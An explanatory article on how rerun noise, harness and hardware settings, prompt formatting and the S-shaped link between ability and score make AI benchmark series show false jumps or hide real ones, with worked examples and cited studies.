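# Measurement error and metric nonlinearity in AI benchmark histories: how they create and hide apparent jumps

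## What does a benchmark series measure, and why does it move unevenly?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. An item might be a multiple-choice question in graduate-level chemistry or a software bug that the model has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right. Testers often let a model attempt each item several times, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) calls each attempt a trial.

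A benchmark series is a list of models' scores on one benchmark, or on an index that combines several, ordered by the models' release dates. People use these series to track AI progress because the scores already exist, carry dates and cover many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The main weakness of this practice, as the paper also points out, is that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that scores get so close to the ceiling that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between models. To get round this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

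Building a benchmark series also requires choosing which models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared the same data in four ways. One version was a record series, which kept only models that beat every earlier score. Another kept the main numbered releases of three large developers. The last two converted the records into daily values, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The report's broad conclusions held in all four versions, but the answer to a question about single large steps could still depend on the version.

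A single score can be used to estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different choice of items would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

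### One equation for a reported score

Three things go into a reported score, and it helps to write them down once:

reported score = f(ability) + harness offset + random error

or, in symbols, s = f(θ) + h + e.

Ability, θ, is the unobserved capability the score is meant to reflect, which a statistical model places on a numerical scale. The function f converts ability into the average score a model would get under a fixed reference procedure. The offset h is the shift in score from using a different harness, which is everything around the model in a test: the prompt, tools, retries, time and hardware limits, and the way answers are read and scored. The random error e is the remaining variation, most of which appears as different results when the same model is run twice on the same test. Measurement error is h and e together.

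A model's score can rise without any gain in ability if a tester switches to a better prompt or the model has a lucky run. Scores can also stay flat as models improve. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

That second case comes from the shape of f. Since a percentage cannot fall below 0 or climb above 100, f has to flatten at both ends, and Epoch AI gives it the S-shaped logistic form used in item response theory, a family of models from educational testing:

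expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty (145.4 on its index): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in ability therefore raises the ARC-AGI score by more than twice as many percentage points.

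The harness offset would drop out of every comparison if it were the same for every model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds for agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools. It split the variation in results from nearly 31,000 recorded attempts on 22 benchmarks into parts due to the model, the harness, the task and the interactions between them. A harness that suits some models better than others can change their order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rankings of complete systems (a model in its own harness) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while the rankings of the underlying models had 0.15 to 0.84. On some benchmarks, then, h varies so much from model to model that a series of model scores largely measures pairings of model and harness.

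The size of e also differs between tests, even when the average score is the same. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to give the same result when a question was repeated, but they were less consistent on a task about the validity of logical arguments.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar equation, in which a score is the model's latent quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity. The bias includes effects such as test items leaking into training data. Validity falls as models outgrow the items, so the noise term grows as the benchmark ages. The formula is linear in quality, with no f that flattens, so the loss of sensitivity near the ceiling has to appear as extra noise. The two equations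 have much the same effect when inferring ability from a score, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in the inferred ability where f is nearly flat.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how precisely a benchmark score determines a model's value on Epoch AI's index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives an index value of about 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4. The post assumes that the noise in the score is the same at every level, but notes that this fails near 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's own model, the noise is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With that kind of noise, the margin would still be wider at 95% than at 50%, but by a factor of a little over two instead of more than five. Uneven error also affects indices built on capability estimates. *The Price of Intelligence*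 (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on such estimates, reports that their measurement error is "far from uniform".

The equation treats ability as a single number, but models have specialities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the reading of images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. When the lead in a series passes back and forth between developers, some of these differences will look like progress or decline.

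### Increments, jumps and tails

An increment is the change in score or ability between two consecutive points of a series. For scores, the equation gives

increment = [f(θ₂) − f(θ₁)] + (h₂ − h₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

and each bracket is a reason for uneven movement. Increments would be uneven even with perfect measurement. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so one step may cover two months of work and the next seven. And ability itself may rise faster in some periods than in others. Progress volatility is this last kind of unevenness: the real variation in how much ability rises from one period to the next.

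A jump is an increase far larger than one would expect from the recent trend and its usual variation. Forecasters sometimes forget to account for the variation. A six-point increase is remarkable in a series that always rises by two points, but ordinary in one that rises by anything from zero to eight. A jump differs from an acceleration, in which the trend itself becomes steeper and stays so, though both can happen at once. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, brought both a one-off rise in level and a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four measures it examined.

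Jumps are rare, extreme values in the tail of a distribution, and how often they occur depends heavily on the tail's shape. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. A common heavy-tailed alternative is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. When it is scaled to the same standard deviation, such a value turns up about once in 600 draws. Twenty or thirty releases are seldom enough to tell which distribution is closer to the truth.

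### Why forecasters fit a distribution to past increments

Jumps are rare, so counting them gives a forecaster little data. The forecaster can instead fit a distribution to all the ordinary increments of the past and use its tail to estimate the chance of an increment larger than any so far.

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. They were interested in whether very capable AI would arrive gradually ("slow" takeoff) or abruptly ("hard" takeoff). They measured each improvement in logits, the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. They then modelled the logarithm of each improvement's size as a trend that declines with the number of earlier records, plus a normally distributed error term. From the spread of that term, they concluded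 that improvements about ten times the recent size should occur roughly once in 50 improvements, though their calculation gives a factor of 7.4.

Forecasters also reason this way without a formula. One example is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering by a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Two coding models had done much better than the forecaster expected, but this changed the forecast only a little because some variation and the occasional large step are normal. The forecast changed more when the next releases also beat expectations.

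What both approaches need is the spread of increments in ability. What a benchmark series supplies is the spread of increments in scores. Erdil and Sevilla's model has one error term, so rerun noise and changes of harness go into the same spread as real surprises in progress. Suppose for the moment that f is a straight line, that h never changes, and that the random errors are independent of one another and of ability, with standard deviation σ. Then

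variance of score increments = variance of ability increments + 2σ²

The factor of two arises because each increment contains the errors of both scores, and the variances of independent errors add when one score is subtracted from the other. Subtraction removes the large part that the two scores have in common, the level of ability, but leaves the noise from both.

Progress volatility accumulates over time because an unusually good model gives its successors a higher starting point. Random error doesn't accumulate, because in the total change over ten releases the intermediate errors cancel and only the first and last remain. A forecaster who mistakes error for volatility will therefore overstate uncertainty by more the further ahead they forecast. Normally distributed error can also lead forecasters to understate uncertainty, because it makes heavy-tailed ability increments look closer to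 normal.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical benchmark on which ability adds exactly 2 points to the score with every release. There is no progress volatility and there has never been a jump. Each reported score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Here are six releases with errors of a typical size:

| Release | Score without error | Random error | Reported score | Increment |
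|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +0.4 | 50.4 | |
| 2 | 52 | −1.2 | 50.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 54 | +2.1 | 56.1 | +5.3 |
| 4 | 56 | −0.8 | 55.2 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 58 | +0.5 | 58.5 | +3.3 |
| 6 | 60 | −1.0 | 59.0 | +0.5 |

The reported scores would mislead a reader into seeing a stall, a breakthrough at release 3, a disappointing successor and a partial recovery. A series that kept only record scores would omit release 4, whose lower score is the best clue that release 3 had been lucky.

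The error variance of one score is 1.5² = 2.25, so the variance of the difference between two successive scores is 4.5 and its standard deviation is about 2.1, slightly more than the true gain of 2 points. With normally distributed errors, about 17% of releases score lower than the one before, and another 17% appear to gain more than 4 points, twice the true amount. About 3% appear to gain more than 6 points, so over thirty releases we should expect error alone to produce about one apparent gain of more than three times the true amount.

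A lucky score raises one increment and lowers the next, so measurement error tends to make an above-trend increment follow a below-trend one, and vice versa. Error alone puts two increments in a row above the trend one time in six, compared with one in four if increments were independent. This somewhat supports the Redwood forecaster's instinct that a second surprise is stronger evidence than the first, as long as the harness did not change in between.

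A forecaster who mistakes the 2.1 points for volatility in progress and looks twelve releases ahead would expect a gain of 24 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1 × √12, or about 7.3. That implies a chance of about 5% that ability will rise by 36 points or more, when in this hypothetical world the chance is zero.

Noise on this scale can also hide real volatility. Suppose ability gains varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, half the average gain. The standard deviation of the score increments would rise from about 2.1 to about 2.3. An estimate based on only twenty increments varies by about 0.4 in either direction by chance, so the forecaster could not tell from the spread of the increments whether ability gains were steady or volatile.

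Ho and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic simulation. They generated artificial scores on many benchmarks, fitted their index to them and looked for a sudden steepening of the trend. In data with no steepening, the procedure detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using the procedure to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

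## How much does a score change when the same model takes the same test again?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained to repair software, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran the full test ten times with the same harness, R2E-Gym, and the same settings. The average score was 34.4%, but single runs ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%. If the lowest and highest scores had been reported under two different model names, readers would have inferred a gain of 5.4 points.

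This variation is the random error e in the equation for a reported score. To estimate its size, we have to separate chance in which items were on the test from chance in how the model did on them.

### Two standard errors for one score

The usual measure of a score's uncertainty is the binomial standard error:

binomial standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the score as a fraction and N is the number of items. For 34.4% on 500 tasks it comes to 2.1 points. The formula treats every item as a fresh draw from a large pool of similar items, so it covers both kinds of luck. It is the right measure for generalized accuracy, the score on software repairs at large.

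For benchmark accuracy, where the 500 tasks stay the same, we need a different formula. Suppose the model solves item i with probability pᵢ. The result of one attempt then has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when the model solves the item half the time and zero when it always or never does. If the attempts are independent, their variances add, and the score has

rerun variance = (1/N) × mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

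The rerun standard error is the square root of this. It is smaller than the binomial one because

p(1 − p) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across items

and the rerun formula leaves out the last term, which comes from some items being harder than others. Take a test of 500 items, half of which a model always solves and half of which it never solves. The model scores 50% every time, so the rerun error is zero, but the binomial formula still gives 2.2 points. The two formulas agree only if the model has the same chance on every item.

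DeepSWE-preview's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the binomial formula gives 2.1. Random variation between runs therefore accounts for about half of the binomial variance, and differences in difficulty between tasks account for the rest.

Rerun error is the one that matters for the change in score from one model to the next, because successive models face the same items. If the test happens to contain many easy tasks, they raise every model's score, and most of the effect disappears when we subtract one score from another. The worked example in the previous section assumed the same error of 1.5 points, so its false stalls and breakthroughs are realistic in size for this benchmark.

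### Sixty thousand attempts at software repair

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and a minimal one of their own called nano-agent. They ran each model at the temperature its developers recommend and at zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, or word fragment, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

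Within a configuration, the gap between the best and the worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviations went from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Here are five of the twelve configurations, next to the binomial standard error for the same score:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean score | Binomial standard error | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
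| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The last row looks odd, because a rerun error almost as large as the binomial error would mean that all 500 tasks were about equally hard for the model. Chance may be part of the explanation, since ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The attempts in a run may also not have been independent. For example, a slow server could cause failures on many tasks at once, which the rerun formula does not account for.

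Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if a model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs nine runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points (at the 5% significance level), and 36 runs to detect a difference of one point. By the same formula, comparing single runs of two models gives that chance only when the true difference is at least about six points. Many announced gains on this benchmark are smaller than that.

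### Several tries at each task

Repeated runs also show how much a score depends on the number of attempts a model gets. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the model solves item i with probability pᵢ, these are 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ and pᵢᵏ, and the benchmark's score on each metric is the average over items. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both metrics from a limited number of recorded runs. With ten runs of a task, for example, they estimate pass@5 as the fraction of all possible sets of five of those runs that include at least one success.

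In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five tries, it would therefore solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37% only some of the time, and 47% never. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, was steadier. In nano-agent, it had a pass@5 of 76.2%, a pass^5 of 49.1%, and a single-attempt score of 63.5%.

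We can use these figures to roughly check the rerun formula. If we assume the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) and fit it to DeepSWE-preview's results, the formula predicts a rerun standard error of 1.3 to 1.4 points. The observed value is 1.5, so chance differences between attempts explain most of the variation, at least for this configuration.

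DeepSWE-preview scores 18.5 points higher with five attempts instead of one when any success earns credit. The largest such gain among the twelve configurations was 24.9 points. If a developer reports a single-attempt score for one model and a best-of-five score for its successor, the benchmark series will show a jump larger than almost any real one.

### Why a temperature of zero doesn't help

In the experiment, the standard deviation at zero temperature was unchanged in two of the six pairs of model and harness and higher in the other four. A model at zero temperature always picks the likeliest token, so in principle it should give the same answer every time.

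The randomness comes from the computers that run the model. They round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the machine is handling at the same time. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model writes, and the model then continues from a different text.

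Runs of the same agent diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at zero. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at zero temperature had to add a method to the part of the Django web framework that splits lists into pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run planned to search for the relevant class and the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched one file and inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

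Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, found that the variation also persists outside software repair. They ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing. The spread between runs at zero temperature was comparable to the spread at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average scores but didn't narrow the spread, and neither did more reasoning effort. A perfect evaluator did narrow the spread for strategies that search through many partial solutions and judge each one, because errors in those judgments add randomness.

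Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable can also lower the average score. It cut DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, and results can still vary between runs.

### What repeated runs can buy

The obvious remedy is to run the test several times and average. With R runs of every item, the variance of the average as an estimate of how the model would do on new items is

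(1/N) × [variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R]

More runs shrink only the second term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms for 16 models, running each five times on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variation to remove. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

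That limit applies to claims about new problems. If we care only about the score on these 99 problems, the first term drops out and the error shrinks towards zero as we add runs. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a 95% interval 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the same 99. Applying the binomial formula to the 495 attempts as if they were independent items gives a width of 8.6 points, which is too narrow for new problems and too wide for the same 99. When Zhou and colleagues used the correct intervals for new problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

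Their tests ran at a temperature of 0.3 and asked for a program in a single reply. Agents that work in many steps can be much less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools such as web search, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires models to combine facts from several documents. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between items:

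intraclass correlation = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

A value near 1 means that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails any question. The median in the LeetCode study was 0.74. On GAIA and FRAMES, the values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, and the lowest was for GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a rise in the intraclass correlation as a sign that a gain in accuracy is genuine. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 scored 44.2% and GPT-4o 6.6%, with intraclass correlations of 0.63 and 0.30. But the correlation can rise while the score becomes noisier. GPT-4o failed nearly all of the 26 questions, which left little variation of any kind. Its variance figures imply a rerun standard error of about 4 points for a single run, compared with about 6 for GPT-5. The conclusion holds here because the gain of almost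 38 points is far larger than either error, not because the correlation rose.

For a fixed number of attempts, both studies found that it is better to test more items than to run each item more times. But Zhou and colleagues note that writing and checking a new item costs money, and by their figures repeated runs become worthwhile once a new item costs more than about 3.5 attempts do.

A ranking based on single runs can easily be wrong. In the ReasonBENCH experiments, the best reasoning strategy on a test of 100 questions scored higher than its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between single runs. For models, the figure was 88%. If the scores are roughly normal, 77% means that the true gap between the two strategies was about one standard deviation of a single run's score. The typical confidence interval for a model's average score was about five points wide after three runs, 3.2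 after ten and just under two after thirty.

### When the machine is part of the test

The amount of memory and processing power available to an agent that writes and runs programs can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The company's engineers kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the resources, across six settings. These ranged from a strict setting, which stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, to one with no limit.

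The score was 6 points higher without resource limits than at the strictest setting. Infrastructure errors, in which the computer failed rather than the model's solution, fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With the limits removed entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data tools, which exhausts a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

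So the effect of the machine depends on how the model tends to work, and a tester can't correct for it by adding the same number of points to every score. It also depends on the benchmark. When the engineers gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, scores rose by only 1.54 points. They noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, possibly because the servers were busier at some hours, but they didn't measure this. They advise doubting any lead of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their machines.

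Time limits can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* compared two agent programs running the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench and found a score gap of up to 29.9 points, which closed when the agents had more time for each task.

### How Terminal-Bench changed its tasks

The team behind Terminal-Bench has revised the benchmark several times, partly in response to such findings. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a page from a data company that contributes to the benchmark, lists the versions:

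| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set of tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others revised |

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method of running tasks with far more resources than they need and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every current model family solved in all five tries, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions and two with other unresolved problems. Timeouts and errors became rarer than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur when models refuse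 a task or exceed their output limit.

Removing and repairing tasks makes each score more reliable but makes scores harder to compare across versions of a test. Removing tasks that every model solved lowers all scores a little. A model that solved 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%, and if two of those solved tasks are removed, it scores 23 of 72, or 31.9%, with no change in ability. Repairs can raise scores by much more. In version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), repairs alone raised the score of Anthropic's agent Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 by about 12 points.

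Testers can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, they must run the models again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the recorded attempts. If the third changes, the old results remain valid.

### Which errors average out

Random error in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a rerun standard error of 1.5 points falls to about 0.5 after ten runs and to 0.25 after 36. Averaging more runs also reduces the effect of changes in server load, but only if testers spread the runs over different hours and days. Ten runs on the same evening share that evening's conditions, so their agreement makes the average look more accurate than it is.

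Running a test more times doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. Too little memory, too short a time limit, a faulty task checker, and the choice of prompt and scoring method each shift the average in one direction. In the equation, these effects belong to the harness offset h, except for faulty tasks, which change the benchmark itself. If each new model gets a machine with more resources than the last, the offset adds a steady upward trend to the scores. If testers change the machine or the tasks once, the scores show a single apparent jump.

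Testers can measure an offset by running the same models under the old and new conditions, as the auditors did with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. The two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.958), but the gains varied by agent and reached 12 points. A forecaster combining the two versions into one series therefore needs scores on both for each model near the join. With only an average correction, part of the version change would remain in the differences between successive scores and look like progress for some models and decline for others.

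## How much does a score depend on how the question is put and the answer is read?

The harness offset h comes from the text of a test as well as from its hardware and time limits. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the benchmark supplies the question, the options and the correct answer. The tester still has to word the instruction, label the options (A to D or 1 to 4), order them, and decide whether to show solved examples first and how to separate them. The tester also has to choose a way to identify the model's answer from its output. Two careful testers can make different choices and get different scores from the same model.

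### Why formatting can change an answer

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far, so even an extra comma changes these probabilities slightly. Like the rounding differences between runs, these changes matter mostly when two options are almost tied.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shows that the order of the options can change the answers of small models built for making choices. Its experiments first presented each option on its own, to measure the model's certainty independently of order, and then compared its answers with the options in their original order and shuffled. When the model's certainty about its favourite was below 0.8, more than a third of the answers changed. Between 0.9 and 0.999 about 17% changed, and above that 7%. The order mostly affected which of the model's few highest-ranked options it chose.

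Testers read answers in two main ways. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a letter or number. If the model gives the right answer in a form the program doesn't expect, it gets no credit. In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The tester takes each option as a possible continuation of the question and computes

option score = (1/n) × sum of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

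where n is the number of tokens in the option, and then picks the option with the highest score. Every answer is readable this way, but the score also depends on how common the option's wording is, so a familiar phrase can beat a correct but unusual one. Testers usually score chat models by generation, while some widely used evaluation software uses likelihoods by default.

### From 76 points to a single character

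Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting could move a model's score by up to 76 points on a set of language tasks, an often-quoted figure for prompt sensitivity. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller change in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They varied only the character that separates the solved examples before a question, trying 30 characters, including commas, hashes and question marks.

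On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the gap between scores with the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A tester could put any of these models in first place by choosing the character. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (29 points).

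GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But the gap between the best and worst of 30 settings depends heavily on one bad setting. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of that variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points, still about four times the typical rerun error on SWE-bench Verified.

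*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of changes that keep a question's meaning: typos and spacing errors, additions such as a persona, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and paraphrases. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, where even a swap between two neighbours counts as a change. One such swap lowers the rank correlation (1 means identical order) only to 0.94, and the mildest changes gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

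Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by up to 6.5 points, but testers don't add typos when they run a benchmark. Padding and paraphrases are closer to the choices testers make, and they lowered the average by at most 1.9 and 0.4 points, respectively.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into differences between items and changes in whether the model got the same item right as the prompt changed. The second part was about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares also include random variation between runs.

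### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of these losses are failures to read the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five wrappers, which are templates that tell the model how to lay out its reply. One asked for the bare answer, another for JSON (a data format that other programs can read), two for labelled lines, and one for reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies. The index is the accuracy with the best wrapper minus the accuracy with the worst, and Mehta computes the same gap for the share of replies that the scoring program could read:

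| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with formatting marks that the prompt had forbidden. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. In a regression that controlled for model, task and wrapper, each ten-point drop in the percentage of readable replies was associated with a drop of about eight points in accuracy.

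This relationship is strong partly because unreadable replies count as wrong, so accuracy can't exceed the readable share. Mehta also cut off every reply at 24 tokens. That leaves little room for a model that has to reason first, so the cutoff probably caused some of the unreadable replies.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts to compare likelihood scoring with a second language model that judged written answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Across 12 prompts, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between prompts for four open models rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

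The judge helped less on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. There, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked the answers to 50 sampled questions from each benchmark. All 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions. So individual answers to hard questions still depended on the prompt, but the average score hardly moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

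On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results as stable as a judge model's, so a judge model isn't always necessary.

### The fragility grid

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) looked at which items' results change when the harness changes. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from four older benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA) under 26 configurations. Of these, 24 combined four prompt templates with six option orders and used generation scoring, and the other two used different prompts and likelihood scoring. All runs were at zero temperature. Parupudi calls the table of right and wrong answers a fragility grid.

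The top model in the reference configuration, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the harness. Its rivals moved too, so the winner changed:

| Template | Configurations | Winners | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | gemma4-31b (6) | 87.3–88.6% |
| Letters in brackets | 6 | gemma4-31b (6) | 81.5–82.5% |
| Letters, with a longer instruction | 6 | gemma4-31b (4), qwen3-14b (2) | 74.2–75.4% |
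| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b (6) | 60.1–62.8% |
| No labels, likelihood scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b (1), mixtral-8x7b (1) | 60.5–61.0% |

Option order had little effect on total scores. With the plain letter template, gemma4-31b's score stayed within 1.3 points across all six orders. About 9% of its correct answers in the original order became wrong in at least one other order, but other answers changed from wrong to right. It lost first place in every order when digits replaced the letters.

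Parupudi then asked which items account for the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. An item is stable for a model if the result is the same in all 26 configurations. On the items that were stable for both models, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results, four differed on one item, and two had disagreements that cancelled out. On average, unstable items accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours. Parupudi concludes that the stable items don't support the order of neighbouring models, but doesn't claim that the models are equally capable.

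This conclusion depends on a very strict definition of stability. An item counts in a model's favour only if that model gets it right in all 26 configurations and its neighbour gets it wrong in all 26. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting an item right in each configuration would get it right in all 26 only about a quarter of the time. Depending on the pair, only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items, or 2% to 9%, were stable for both models. A real difference between two similar models would usually look more like one getting an item right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and Parupudi's method would count that item as unstable.

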